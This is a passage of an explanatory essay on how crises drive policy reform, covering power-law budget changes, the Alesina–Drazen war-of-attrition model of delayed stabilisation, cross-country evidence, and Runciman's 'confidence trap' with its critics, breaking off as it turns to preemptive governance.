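The "law" in the title is a power law, which means that the frequency of changes of size x is proportional to x to the power −α, where α is a constant. If α were 2, changes of 40% would be a quarter as common as changes of 20%, and changes of 80% a quarter as common as changes of 40%. Extreme changes are much more likely under a power law than under a bell curve. A power law forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales for both size and frequency, and the evidence for the budget law relied largely on such graphs.

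Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, objects that several other distributions also give something close to a straight line. Fatke applied a stricter test to the 204 yearly changes in government spending that Christian Breunig and Bryan Jones had used. The test generates artificial data from the best-fitting power law and checks how often they fit worse than the real data do. A result of 0.1 or less would rule out the power law. The results were 0.25 for total spending, 0.62 for domestic spending and 0.42 for defence, so the test did not rule it out. However, three other heavy-tailed curves fitted the data about equally well. Each series had only 48 to 69 changes large enough to include, which is probably too few to tell the curves apart.

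Fatke's result does not challenge the basic pattern of many small changes and a few huge ones, because all the remaining candidates are compatible with that pattern. But the result means we cannot be confident in any formula for how often the largest changes should occur.

The choice of measure can change the result. *The other side of chaos* (Workman and Thomas, 2025) examined 21,918 changes in county budgets in West Virginia before and after the federal government sent out COVID-19 aid. L-kurtosis, which describes the whole distribution with a single number, barely moved, which would suggest that the budgets stayed stable. But a method that looks only at the largest increases showed that spending surges had become bigger and more frequent. Most research on punctuated equilibrium still relies on some form of kurtosis, which can miss a change at one end of the distribution.

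We cannot tell from any of these measures whether a large change was a good one. The legislature in the worked example closes the gap exactly only by assumption. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen acknowledge that fads and bandwagons, in which people act because others are acting, also produce a few huge changes among many small ones. An abrupt reform could be a correction that was years overdue or an overreaction to something trivial, and the kurtosis of the distribution would be the same either way. We can know that the Patriot Act was a punctuation without knowing how well it fitted the threat.

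### Are dictatorships more punctuated?

The theory gives two conflicting predictions about authoritarian government. Dictators face fewer veto points, so they should find it easier to adjust policy. But they also censor the press and lack elections that would reveal what is going wrong. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil*, expected the second effect to be larger. An elected government can ignore a problem until voters are likely to punish it, while a dictator can ignore it until people are close to revolt. Revolting is much harder and riskier than voting, so a problem should have to get worse before a dictator acts.

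One study compared Brazilian budgets under military rule, from 1964 to 1985, with those under elected presidents from 1995 to 2010. L-kurtosis was 0.409 for the military period and 0.382 for the democratic one. The study counts this as support for its hypothesis, while calling the difference modest. Counting it as support seems generous, because when L-kurtosis was calculated separately for each year, the averages for the two periods were almost identical and the difference was not statistically significant. The gap between 0.409 and 0.382 is also about a tenth of the gap between Britain and Belgium, which are both democracies.

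Brazil is a better test of the information argument than of the argument about veto points. The constitution of 1988 kept much of the president's control over the budget, and Congress could move money around but not authorise new spending. Formal friction therefore changed less than one might expect, while the press and the opposition became far freer. If free information made budgets much smoother, the effect should have appeared in Brazil. The data have a gap from 1986 to 1994, when Brazil was writing a constitution and suffering hyperinflation, so the comparison leaves out some of the most turbulent years.

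In the other detailed test that Rey and colleagues discuss, a study of Hong Kong, Wai Fung Lam and Kwan Nok Chan argue that centralised power insulates officials from outside pressure until that pressure threatens the regime, and that officials then respond drastically. They found less punctuation before Hong Kong's political transition, when its colonial rulers were opening the government to public consultation. In Brazil the two most punctuated years came shortly before the military gave up power. Rey and colleagues suggest that the military rulers, facing an economic crisis and protests, had to deal quickly with problems they had long neglected.

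Hong Kong has its own budget and an unusual colonial history, so it is a poor guide to mainland China. The evidence from both places fits the idea that democracies adapt more smoothly, a different version of which David Runciman also holds, but supports it only weakly. Democratic budgets clearly also go through long periods of little change interrupted by abrupt shifts.

### How much disasters explain

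The statistics alone cannot show that disasters are unimportant. Baumgartner and colleagues assume, but cannot observe, that changes in the thousands of conditions a government deals with, taken together, roughly follow a normal distribution. If serious problems arrive in bursts, as wars and financial crashes do, policy would also change in bursts even without friction. Cavalieri (2025), in *The shape of the budget*, attributes the rare extreme shifts in European budgets to crises.

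The best evidence against the view that only disasters cause abrupt policy change comes from France. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a study of French government spending since 1820. Excluding periods of war and foreign occupation lowered the kurtosis, so such shocks do matter, but the budgets remained nearly as punctuated. Smaller crises, such as recessions, may still have played a part, but the result suggests that a government can produce abrupt changes by acting on its own backlog, as Congress did with pensions in 1950.

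In the introduction to a collection of articles on crisis policymaking, Baumgartner (2025) writes that crises can open windows for reform but can also reinforce inertia or lead to merely symbolic responses. This is consistent with the threshold model, since an emergency may use up the attention that a slower problem needed.

It also offers an explanation of why the Exxon Valdez spill led to a law and the Argo Merchant spill did not. By 1989 oil had kept spilling for another twelve years while Congress failed to act, so the second accident may have needed to add much less to the pressure for reform. But nobody measured that pressure before either spill, so this theory, like Kingdon's, is easy to fit to a single case afterwards.

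## Crises end deadlocks over who pays for reform

In the threshold model, a legislature acts late because it is slow to notice a problem or to agree on a remedy. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explain why delay also happens when everyone noticed the problem long ago. They use "stabilisation" to mean a change of policy that closes a large deficit and stops the inflation that often comes with it. They argue that countries keep running deficits that everyone knows will have to end because each group in society wants the deficit gone but hopes another group will pay for it.

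France went through such a deadlock in the 1920s. Once it became clear that German reparations would not solve the budget problem, the parties fought over which taxes to raise, not whether to raise them. In the autumn of 1922 a centrist finance minister proposed a 20% increase in income tax across the board. The Conservatives preferred taxes on goods, which fell mostly on the poor, and the Socialists preferred a levy on capital, so both opposed the plan. The Chamber of Deputies then did nothing for eighteen months, while inflation rose sharply and investors moved their money abroad. Raymond Poincaré finally stabilised the budget in 1926 with a programme quite similar to the one he had proposed in 1924. It raised indirect taxes and the income tax on the lower middle class, and cut rates substantially for the richest taxpayers.

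Britain also had a large deficit after the war, but the Conservatives dominated politics and closed it quickly, in ways that suited their supporters.

### When a group gives in

Alesina and Drazen treat this kind of deadlock as a war of attrition, a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one of them drops out. Two groups can each block a reform, and whichever gives in first pays more than half the bill. Waiting hurts both, because the government prints money in the meantime and because lobbying against the other side's plan takes effort. Each group knows how much waiting costs it but not how much it costs the other. A group therefore holds out as long as

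(chance that the other side yields in the next period) × (gain if it does) > (cost of waiting one more period).

Suppose a reform costs 30, and the group that concedes first pays 20 while the other pays 10. Each group then saves 10 if the other concedes first. If waiting costs a group 2 a year, it waits only while it sees more than a 20% chance per year that the other will concede, because 20% of 10 is 2. If inflation worsens and waiting costs it 4 a year, it needs a chance of more than 40%.

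This chance falls as the deadlock goes on. The groups that suffer most give in first, so the longer an opponent has held out, the less it is likely to be suffering and the longer it can continue. For example, if each group's waiting cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 a year, and interest is ignored, then after t years the chance per year that the other side yields is 1/(t + 2). A group with a waiting cost of c gives in after 10/c − 2 years.

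| Years of deadlock | Chance per year that the other side yields | Yearly waiting cost of a group that gives in now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 4 |
| 3 | 20% | 2 |
| 8 | 10% | 1 |

If the two groups have waiting costs of 2 and 1, the group with the higher cost gives in after three years and the reform passes. Nothing has to happen in the third year to cause this. Alesina and Drazen point out that real stabilisations often don't coincide with any large visible change in circumstances, and that governments often adopt plans they rejected earlier, as Israel did in July 1985. So in this model a crisis can speed up reform but isn't necessary for it.

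The delay occurs because neither group knows the other's costs. If they did, the group with a cost of 2 would see that it was bound to lose and would give in on the first day. There would also be no delay if the groups split the bill equally, since neither could gain by waiting. A more unequal split makes the delay longer. If the loser had to pay 25 and the winner 5, the gain from winning would double to 20 and the deadlock would last six years instead of three. Alesina and Drazen use the inequality of the split as a rough measure of political polarisation.

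The model also predicts that the group least able to endure the delay will pay for the reform. If inflation hurts the poor most, the poor will pay. The terms of the reform then depend on who could hold out longest, and may have little to do with what caused the deficit or what would prevent another.

A deadlock won't end by itself if every group would rather live with the problem than pay the larger share of the cost of reform. Alesina and Drazen suggest this as one reason why France, which ran deficits without high inflation in the 1930s, did not resolve them before the Second World War.

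### How a crisis can leave everyone better off

If delaying reform is wasteful and pain shortens the delay, more pain could be a good thing. In *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms*, Drazen and Grilli (1990; published 1993) built a model in which very high inflation raises welfare by giving groups a reason to settle their conflict. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) explain in *Who Adjusts and When?* that a crisis does direct harm but also brings reform forward, so society gains overall if the benefit of earlier reform is larger than the harm.

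In the worked example, suppose an unexpected crisis after one year doubles the first group's waiting cost from 2 to 4 a year. By then, the group sees a 33% chance per year that its opponent will yield. It needed only a 20% chance to keep waiting before the crisis, but it now needs 40%, so it gives in at once. Without the crisis it would have lost two years later, so it saves two years of waiting at the old cost, or 4 in total. The second group, which wins, saves 2. Both groups are better off if the damage from the crisis itself is less than 4 for the first and less than 2 for the second.

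This result holds only if the reform removes the harm people suffer during the delay. Otherwise, there is nothing to gain by having it sooner. The crisis also has to hurt the group that would have given in anyway. If it makes the other group give in instead, that group pays 10 more than it would have, and it may be worse off even if the country as a whole gains.

The effect of extra pain also depends on whether it comes as a surprise. If waiting had hurt every possible group twice as much from the start, and everyone had known this, the deadlock would have lasted a year and a half instead of three years, but the two groups would still have lost a total of 9 by waiting. Drazen and Grilli report a similar result for indexation, which raises wages or other payments automatically with prices. It makes inflation easier to live with and so delays reform, but it leaves expected social welfare unchanged.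 According to Alesina and colleagues, foreign aid can also delay reform if it makes life easier for all the groups at once.

The groups in Alesina and Drazen's model live forever, so they can recover from any error. A disaster that destroyed one of the groups, or the government that has to collect the taxes, could end the deadlock without reform.

### Rodrik's objection

By the mid-1990s, many economists assumed that crises cause reform. In 1996 the economist Dani Rodrik objected that the claim was partly a tautology and almost impossible to refute, because whenever a country failed to reform, people could say its crisis was not yet severe enough. Luiz Carlos Bresser Pereira, briefly Brazil's finance minister in 1987, said the president had not supported his budget plan for this reason.

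Rodrik's figures show that what counts as "severe enough" can vary widely. Annual inflation before stabilisation was 16% in India in 1991, 159% in Mexico in 1987 and 23,455% in Bolivia in 1985. He thought the question was why South Korea's politicians changed course at the first hint of trouble while Brazil's went to the brink of hyperinflation several times.

Rodrik acknowledged that the war of attrition offers an answer to this. Groups that expect to share the burden fairly evenly have less to gain by holding out, and he thought this favoured the East Asian countries. But the model is also hard to refute, because nobody can observe how much each group loses by waiting. Alesina and colleagues say that stabilisation should become more likely the longer instability lasts, but they cite a study by Hamann and Prati of inflation above 40% a year that did not find this. They suggest that indexation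 had made the inflation bearable. In the worked example, however, the chance of a concession in any given year falls over time, so the finding may not count against the model.

Studies that define a crisis in advance and compare countries are a better reply to Rodrik, because they can test whether crises lead to reform. For some kinds of reform, the results have not supported that claim.

### Deficits and inflation

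Alesina and colleagues made this kind of comparison with data from developed and developing countries between 1960 and 2003. They counted a country as in crisis when its deficit or inflation was in the worst quarter of all observed values, meaning a deficit above 4.75% of GDP or inflation above 14.05%. They then measured how much the deficit or inflation changed over the next one to four years, adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year.

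In the year after a crisis, the deficit fell by an extra 1.5% of GDP in countries without a directly elected president and by 3.4% in countries with one. Alesina and colleagues also used a seven-point scale of constraints on the executive, and their estimates imply that a crisis cut the deficit by 3.6% of GDP where constraints were weakest and by 1.2% where they were strongest. The war-of-attrition model predicts this, because groups have little reason to hold out against a government that can overrule them. The theory of institutional friction would also predict it, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

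Some of the fall probably had nothing to do with reform. A country with an unusually large deficit one year tends to have a smaller one the next even without reform, for example because a recession ends and tax revenue recovers. The test would count that recovery as a response to the crisis. This problem could also distort the comparison between strong and weak governments, but to a lesser extent.

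Drift back towards the average is less of a problem for the earlier test by Easterly and Drazen. They looked at whether countries in the worst tenth later overtook countries whose problems had been milder. Such a drift would narrow the gap between the two groups, but it would not normally reverse their order. This strengthens their finding that countries with extreme inflation did later overtake the others. They did not find the same for budget deficits, and they suggest that the pattern of foreign aid may be part of the reason. So the evidence that a crisis speeds up reform is fairly good for very high inflation and much weaker for deficits.

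### Trade, investment and other structural reforms

Rodrik described one way a crisis could produce reforms that had little to do with its cause. He estimated that, on reasonable assumptions, removing a 50% tariff moves five pesos from some groups to others for every peso the economy gains, which makes the reform politically very difficult. If a government combines this with a programme that ends high inflation and raises everyone's income by 10%, much less than one peso changes hands for each peso gained. Interest groups might then accept the whole package to end the inflation. He thought this helped explain why Latin American governments freed trade and privatised companies while they were fighting inflation.

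This does not usually seem to happen. In *Policies in Hard Times*, Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues (2021) studied 306 financial crises in 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. About a third were episodes of inflation of 20% or more, and the rest were debt or banking crises. They scored market-oriented reforms in several parts of the economy from 0 to 1, and compared the change in scores over the five years from the start of a crisis with the change over the same period in countries that were not in the aftermath of one. The table gives the estimated effect of a crisis on five of the scores, with an asterisk marking effects that are unlikely to be due to chance.

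| Area of reform | All countries | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets for farm exports | +0.012 | +0.005 | −0.014 |
| Tariffs | +0.004 | +0.014 | +0.012 |
| Payments for foreign trade | −0.040* | −0.022 | −0.072* |
| Telecoms and electricity | −0.013 | −0.014 | −0.012 |
| Investment and borrowing across borders | −0.050* | −0.028 | −0.080* |

None of these scores clearly rose after a crisis, and two fell. The figures are consistent with a small improvement in tariffs in democracies, of up to about 0.04, but not with a large one. Gokmen and colleagues conclude that crises have no significant effect in democracies and lead autocracies to reverse reforms, perhaps because rulers who fear being overthrown try to please powerful business interests. This contrast between democracies and autocracies is uncertain. In the two areas where autocracies clearly reversed reforms, the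 estimates for democracies are also negative, and by a rough calculation the difference could be due to chance.

These results don't contradict the evidence on inflation, because they concern different reforms. A government has to deal with its deficit to end a debt crisis, but it doesn't have to open up to foreign investment. It may even have good reason to stop money from leaving the country for a while, which would count as a step backwards on these scores.

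Other studies of structural reform disagree about how much economic crises matter. In *Crises, What Crises?*, Campos, Hsiao and Nugent examined trade and labour market reforms in more than 100 countries between 1950 and 2000. The effects varied by region and by the measure of crisis, but in general political crises and political institutions mattered more than economic crises. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Crisis* (2012) reports that more severe economic crises led to faster reform in post-communist countries. But most of these countries were replacing a planned economy with a market one in the 1990s, so the crises may have affected how fast they reformed more than whether they did.

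## Runciman's argument that surviving crises makes democracies complacent

The political theorist David Runciman is interested in what people carry over from one crisis to the next, whereas economists mostly study each crisis separately. He thinks citizens and politicians in a successful democracy learn mainly that they can survive crises, and he calls the resulting complacency the confidence trap. Much of the argument comes from Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who travelled to the United States in 1831 and wrote about it.

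### Mistakes the Americans could repair

In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville wrote that American laws were often defective, that legislators kept changing them, and that voters often chose poor officials. He thought aristocrats were far better at making laws, because they had more self-control and could pursue a plan for years. America prospered anyway, he argued, because a majority might legislate badly but would not knowingly legislate against its own interests, and because a bad official was soon out of office. The Americans' great advantage, he wrote, was that they could "commit faults which they may afterward repair".

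The advantage holds only if a democracy's errors are recoverable. Tocqueville was describing a community that could put up with bad laws for a while and wait "without destruction" for better ones. He also wrote that democracies learn from experience, and that "many nations may forfeit their existence" while they wait for the consequences of their errors. The essay *Repairable Mistakes* adds that a majority can wear down the courts, local governments and habits of open disagreement that people need to notice and fix later mistakes.

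Runciman turned to Tocqueville about halfway through his project, guided partly by two modern interpreters, Stephen Holmes and Jon Elster. Dylan Riley, who reviewed the book for New Left Review, traces its central argument to Holmes's paper "Saved by Danger, Destroyed by Success". The paper draws on Tocqueville's recollections of the French revolution of 1848. King Louis-Philippe's long reign had made people complacent about the signs of revolt, while the workers' uprising that June frightened property owners into acting together.

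Runciman (2013), in *The Confidence Trap*, asks how it feels to live under a government that usually looks bad at any given moment but does well over decades. Some people become impatient and demand to know why the benefits never arrive when they are needed. Others become complacent, because things have looked bad before and turned out all right. The same person can be both. A politician who threatens to let the government default on its debts, for example, is impatient with the system but also assumes it will survive the threat. Tocqueville called this state of mind fatalism, and Runciman stresses in an interview with Prospect that it can be frantic as well as passive.

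### Seven crises and no moment of truth

A crisis might seem to cure both attitudes by frightening the complacent and giving the impatient a chance to get something done. People who say that a good crisis should never go to waste are hoping for what Runciman calls a moment of truth. He looked for one in seven separate crisis years.

| Year | What alarmed people | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Germany seemed to be winning the First World War | The Allies won, but failed to secure the peace |
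| 1933 | The World Economic Conference in London failed during the Depression | Roosevelt's New Deal and an eventual recovery |
| 1947 | Greece and Turkey seemed likely to come under Soviet control | The Marshall Plan and the policy of containment |
| 1962 | The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, and China defeated India in a border war | Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, and Indian democracy recovered |
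| 1974 | Oil prices and inflation soared, and the Watergate scandal engulfed President Nixon | Nixon resigned, and central bankers later took charge of inflation |
| 1989 | Soviet power in Eastern Europe collapsed without warning | Democracy spread, and its supporters became overconfident |
| 2008 | The bank Lehman Brothers failed | Governments and central banks prevented a second Depression |

Runciman did not find it in any of them. One reason is that nobody can tell during a crisis how serious it is. He found writers predicting the end of democracy in every decade of the past century, including fairly good ones such as the 1920s and 1950s. In the book's preface, he recalls the slaves who whispered to victorious Roman generals that they were mortal. Democratic politicians hear such warnings so often, he thinks, that they can't tell when to take them seriously. The Institute for Government's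 *Big Thinkers*, a summary of one of his talks, describes the result as hysteria, muddling in and muddling out. The public and its leaders are distracted by false alarms while a real problem grows, then improvise a way out that leaves some of the causes in place.

Franklin Roosevelt came closest to a moment of truth. After winning the November 1932 election, he refused to say or do anything about the Depression until he took office the following March. By then things were so bad that everyone at least understood what was at stake. Runciman considers this a rare feat of nerve, and the election the one clear case in which a vote was a turning point.

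### How the Allies won in 1918 and then lost the peace

Runciman divides 1918 into two halves. Because Russia had left the war, he treats the rest of the war as a contest between democracies and German autocracy. Until the summer, many people on the democratic side expected to lose, and people in the Allied capitals expected Paris to fall. The American journalist H. L. Mencken and others admired Erich Ludendorff, the general who dominated the German war effort, as a man of iron will who could simply take decisions, and they saw President Woodrow Wilson as a typical pandering politician.

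Then the fighting turned, and the Allies realized they were going to win. Runciman argues that they won because, although they had made more mistakes than the Germans, they had not got stuck with them. They could also try autocratic methods in wartime and give them up afterwards. Germany's military rulers could not experiment with democracy in the same way, and they found it much harder to admit that a strategy had failed.

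Victory surprised the Allies, who had been preparing to fight into 1919 or 1920. Wilson hoped to use it to make the world safe for democracy through a League of Nations, but he could not win enough support at home, and the United States never joined. Runciman thinks the Allies failed at this for the same reason they had won the war. They were good at moving on, which helps people in trouble but hinders them when they have to finish something.

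Runciman calls this account "stylized, slightly cartoonish". Riley, in the fuller text of his review, thinks it is wrong. He argues that the Allies were bound to win because they had the world's largest industrial economy and its most extensive empire. He also says that Germany let more of its people vote than Britain or Italy did. If he is right, adaptability may have had little to do with the victory. A defender of Runciman could answer that material superiority does not explain why the victors failed to secure the peace, which is the part of the story that matters most for reform.

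But 1918 is the first case in Runciman's series, so it cannot show that surviving crises makes people complacent. He needs a trend across all seven cases to show that.

### A cycle and a build-up

Runciman sees two patterns in the seven cases. One is a cycle of about 15 years in which people drift into trouble, panic, adapt and drift again. He also suggests a longer cycle of about 40 years in the relationship between democracy and finance, with crises in the 1890s, the 1930s, the 1970s and 2008. He considers the cyclical story broadly optimistic. In 1974, for instance, predictions were apocalyptic just when Western countries were about to adapt and Eastern Europe's communist governments were running up the debts that later helped to destroy them.

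The 15-year cycle depends partly on which years Runciman chose. The gaps between his seven crises from 1918 to 2008 average exactly 15 years, but he accepts that 1940, 1968 and 2001 were also candidates. If we include them, the average gap falls to ten years, and several gaps are only six or seven.

The other pattern, the one that worries Runciman, is cumulative. Each time people survive a crisis, they become a little more confident that they can survive anything. He describes this as a moral hazard, meaning that people take bigger risks because they don't expect to suffer the consequences. *Flirting with Disaster* (Plattner, 2014) quotes a passage in which Runciman compares democracy to a game of chicken, which is harmless until it goes wrong. Debt builds up, and governments put off dealing with it because they think they "need not adapt" until things "get really bad".

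Runciman's most direct evidence about an individual comes from the memoirs of Alan Greenspan, who became head of the American central bank in 1987. That year's stock market crash was as large as the one in 1929, but within months investors were richer than before. Two years later the Berlin Wall came down. Runciman concluded from the memoirs that these two events had shaped Greenspan's confidence in the system. He thinks that by 2008, knowing some of the remedies for a financial collapse had made officials less attentive to new threats.

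The same knowledge probably helped a lot once the crash came. Officials acted much earlier than in the 1930s, and the slump was less severe. But the crisis never became bad enough to discredit the people in charge, so they largely stayed in place. The remedies may have delayed deeper reform, much as indexation can when inflation is high.

Surviving crises does justify some confidence. Suppose a democracy is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 1% chance of collapse in each crisis, or fragile, with a 10% chance. A sturdy democracy would survive six crises about 94% of the time, and a fragile one about 53% of the time. After a country survives six, the chance that it is sturdy rises from 50% to 64%. So a record like the one Runciman describes before 2008 justifies only a modest increase in confidence. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same. If politicians take larger risks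 because they feel safe, past survival is even weaker evidence that the democracy will survive the next crisis.

Runciman relies on newspapers, speeches and memoirs. He does not measure anyone's confidence before and after a crisis, so he cannot show that it grew faster than the evidence justified. He leaves the direct tests to psychologists who study reactions to near misses. His conclusion is only slightly pessimistic. He points out that Athenian democracy was also adapting well after 100 years but was over after 200.

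### Which democracies, and which dangers

The trap applies only to countries where people regard democracy as the settled way of running things. Runciman calls the point at which this happens the confidence threshold. He agrees with Tocqueville that the United States had passed it by the 1830s, and he thinks the countries of the Arab Spring had not passed it by 2013. He declines to predict what will happen in countries still below it.

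In *How Democracy Ends*, Runciman (2018) gives a rule of thumb that we might use to identify countries that have passed the threshold, without waiting to see which ones survive. If the losers of an election hand over power peacefully once, a country has the makings of a democracy, and if they do so twice, it has a democracy "that's built to last". The United States had met that standard well before 1861, when Southern states refused to accept Abraham Lincoln's election and went to war. Runciman describes the Civil War as a disaster that Americans drifted into because they believed things would sort themselves out. The war is therefore a good example of the trap, but it also shows that a democracy can pass the threshold and still break down.

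Runciman also describes two kinds of danger that may not fit the pattern of late but successful adaptation, one of which is climate change. Politicians usually get enough warning from a free press, courts and elections to prevent the worst, but these work best when the harm is visible. With climate change, decades can pass between an action and its effects, so people might recognise the danger about 15 years too late, when the error can no longer be undone.

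The other is a danger that moves too fast. At some points in 2008, officials had only hours to save the world economy, and Runciman notes that politicians who play chicken with the national debt assume there will always be time to pull back. According to the Institute for Government's summary, he also gave the example of technological change, because it is hard to grasp what a new technology means while it is still developing. Artificial intelligence fits this description, but it was not one of the four main challenges he identified in 2013, which were war, public finance, the environment and the rise of a plausible rival in China.

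Runciman firmly rejects one conclusion that could be drawn from this, that the crisis of 2008 was too mild and a worse one would have done more good. Anyone who hopes for a bigger shock assumes that the country would survive it, which he calls "the ultimate form of complacency". The economists make the same assumption in their models of beneficial crises.

### What the critics say

Riley mainly objects that Runciman picked the crises to fit his argument. Runciman's 1933 crisis is a failed conference in London, with Hitler's rise to power in the background. The chapter on 1974 covers events from 1971 to 1975 but leaves out 1968, which Riley considers a genuine crisis. Riley also thinks most of the seven were not crises of democracy. He sees the 2008 crash, for example, as a crisis of capitalism, and says Runciman treats it as a series of policy mistakes without asking why economic growth had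 come to depend on so much debt.

Runciman concedes that his selection is somewhat arbitrary. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Confidence Trap* quotes his defence that the crises "form part of a sequence in which various patterns emerge". This is a weak defence, because someone who chooses cases for their resemblance will find a pattern in them. A better defence is that he is illustrating a mechanism, which doesn't require representative examples. The seven cases would then show how complacency could build up, but they would be little evidence of how often it does.

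Riley also objects that Runciman treats democracy as a single conscious being that "holds its breath and survives", leaving out parties, interests and the role of money. When an audience member raised a similar problem in 2013, Runciman answered that he was talking only about established democracies, but that does not really meet the objection. His argument does not need the metaphor, however. A finance minister may put off an unpopular budget, believing that a successor can deal with the debt. Voters who have seen earlier debts brought under control may not punish the minister, and investors may go on lending. Each of them is relying on a future rescue, and a researcher could ask them about it.

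In *Mistakes Get Made*, a review in The Nation, a historian asks who has power and who benefits when "democracy" makes a mistake. Runciman describes the Cuban missile crisis as a victory for democratic improvisation, partly because he claims that the Soviet Union was then the stronger power. But the United States had about nine times as many nuclear weapons. It had also backed an invasion of Cuba and put missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet border. President Kennedy and a few advisers made the decisions in secret. The historian concludes that Kennedy brought the world close to nuclear war, and that it is misleading to blame democracy for this.

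This is the most damaging criticism of any single case. If a handful of men made the choices in secret, their success is poor evidence that democracies adapt well. However, the reviewer also says that Americans wrongly concluded from the crisis that toughness gets results. If so, they became overconfident after a narrow escape, roughly as Runciman's theory predicts.

The people who make the mistakes often don't suffer the consequences. In the 1970s, governments put central bankers in charge of inflation and let interest rates and unemployment rise. After 2008, millions of people were out of work for a long time. Runciman acknowledges that individuals suffer when whole democracies take chances, but he gives little attention to which individuals. The reviewer also doubts that politicians adopted the free-market policies of the 1980s merely by accident, since wealthy and well-organised groups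 had campaigned for them for years.

Delay may result from a war of attrition instead of complacency, with groups holding out against each other over who will bear the costs of reform. If so, the length of delays should depend on how unequally those costs will fall, whereas complacency should make delays longer as a country survives more crises. We cannot tell the two explanations apart from Runciman's seven cases.

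Plattner is much friendlier and finds the account coherent and illuminating. He considers the chapter on 2008 perhaps the least satisfactory, because that crisis seems smaller than the others and did not come from an outside enemy. He sees the earlier cases as part of a struggle between democracy and autocracy, and the years after 1989 as unusual because democracies had no serious rival. Western leaders may therefore have become careless in those years because nobody was threatening them, regardless of how many crises they had survived. Runciman could reply that the lack of a rival makes 2008 his best case, since success alone was enough to cause the trouble. Both explanations fit the period after 1989, so the crash cannot show which is right.

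The political theorist John Keane, writing in The Conversation, accuses Runciman of an old-fashioned faith in strong leaders. But Runciman thinks voters are bad at recognising at the time which leaders will save them, and points out that nobody saw Lincoln as a saviour when he took office.

Keane's other objections are stronger. He argues that since 1945 citizens have built many new ways to detect trouble early, from campaign groups such as Greenpeace to emergency planning laws, and that Runciman ignores them. If these work, democracies may be getting better at avoiding crises. Runciman would probably answer that they also produce more warnings, and that people already have trouble telling which ones are real. That is a fair point, but it does not show that these methods don't work.

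Keane also asks about the democracies that did not muddle through, such as Weimar Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia between the wars. Runciman can reply that they had not passed the confidence threshold. Czechoslovakia is also a doubtful example of a democracy destroying itself, since Germany dismembered it. The omission still matters because, although a history of survivors can show that they become complacent, we would have to study the failures too to learn how often complacency destroys a democracy.

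Keane says that Runciman never properly defines democracy, and the historian Trygve Throntveit (2014) agrees in a review of *The Confidence Trap*. Throntveit overstates this criticism, because Runciman briefly defines democracy as a society with regular elections, a relatively free press and open competition for power. Throntveit makes a better point about deliberate reform. West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, gave the country stability and still left room for reunification four decades later. Runciman counts its adoption as muddling through, though its drafters had planned for change. The example counts against his view that democracies cannot build lasting institutions on purpose. But the West Germans wrote the Basic Law after one of the worst disasters in history, so it does not show that people can build such institutions without a disaster.

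Throntveit is also puzzled by the ending, where Runciman concludes that knowing about the trap does not tell anyone how to escape it, but that it is better to know. If democracies learn nothing from crises, it is hard to see how they could use the warning.

### From the 2015 afterword to artificial intelligence

Runciman became gloomier over the next few years. Riley reports that in the afterword to the 2015 paperback, Runciman argued that the 2008 crisis had been too small to get democracy out of its rut, and that it would take something more like the Second World War. This is close to the wish he had warned against two years earlier. The two positions are consistent if he meant only that nothing smaller would work, but then the remedy is as dangerous as the problem and democracies have no safe way out.

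In *How Democracy Ends*, Runciman changed his argument. The threat of disaster used to galvanise people, he writes, but now it tends to paralyse them. He also thinks it is a mistake to watch for a return of the 1930s, because societies are now richer, older and better informed about what went wrong then. The greater risk is that elections, courts and newspapers carry on as normal but no longer achieve much, so that democracy fails without anyone noticing. In that case there would be no focusing event, and so no crisis to recover from.

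The book has chapters on catastrophe and on technology. In the first, Runciman discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that democracies find it hard to act until people have seen what is at stake, when the event that shows them might itself be the end. He lists killer robots, nuclear war, climate change and bioterrorism among the things that could end democratic politics. But in 2018 he thought intelligent robots were still some way off, and he was more concerned about simpler machines that were already making decisions people were too busy to make. He argued that the companies that control these machines are less accountable than any others in modern political history.

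By 2019 Runciman was less sure that the past century was any guide. In the Los Angeles Times interview *A century of surviving crises left democracy overconfident and vulnerable*, he says that earlier threats tended to come from outside, whereas Donald Trump's presidency and Brexit both began with a vote. He also says that people who warned of serious harm from Brexit kept hearing that the country had been through much worse. This is some of the clearest evidence for the confidence trap, because it shows people using past survival as a reason to discount a warning, though it does not show that the warning was correct.

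Runciman's *The Handover* (2023) deals with AI directly. He argues that people have lived with something like AI for centuries, because states and corporations are also artificial agents. People created them to make decisions and take responsibility for the consequences for longer than any individual could. He expects the effects of AI to depend less on how individuals get along with it than on how states and corporations use it and compete over it.

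So it matters who can still reverse a decision. The Americans Tocqueville described could vote out a bad official at the next election, but voters have no equally simple way to remove an AI system once a ministry or company depends on it.

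## Rules made before any disaster: blinding lasers, recombinant DNA and Y2K

John Keane disagreed with Runciman, arguing that citizens have built many ways to detect trouble early. If these work, governments should sometimes manage to act before anything goes wrong. Preemptive governance means adopting rules or precautions before the harm they address occurs, and its supporters think it can achieve much of the reform that disasters prompt.

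They argue that a disaster helps reformers by getting people's attention and giving them some idea of what went wrong. Neither strictly requires a disaster. An engineer who understands a machine can often work out how it will fail, and a persistent campaign or a fixed deadline can get a busy minister to listen. Acting early can also be easier, because nobody's job or defence plan depends on the dangerous thing yet. The drawback, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that while a technology is new and easy to control, people know too little about its effects to know what to control. By the time they find out, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to control.

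Blinding lasers, recombinant DNA and the Y2K computer fault are among the best-known cases of action taken before a disaster. If the danger was imaginary, they show no foresight and do not support the argument that reform can happen without a crisis. They are also weaker evidence if an earlier harm had already persuaded people to act, or if people gave up little, since governments may not act the same way when they have more to lose.

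### The Red Cross and the laser rifle

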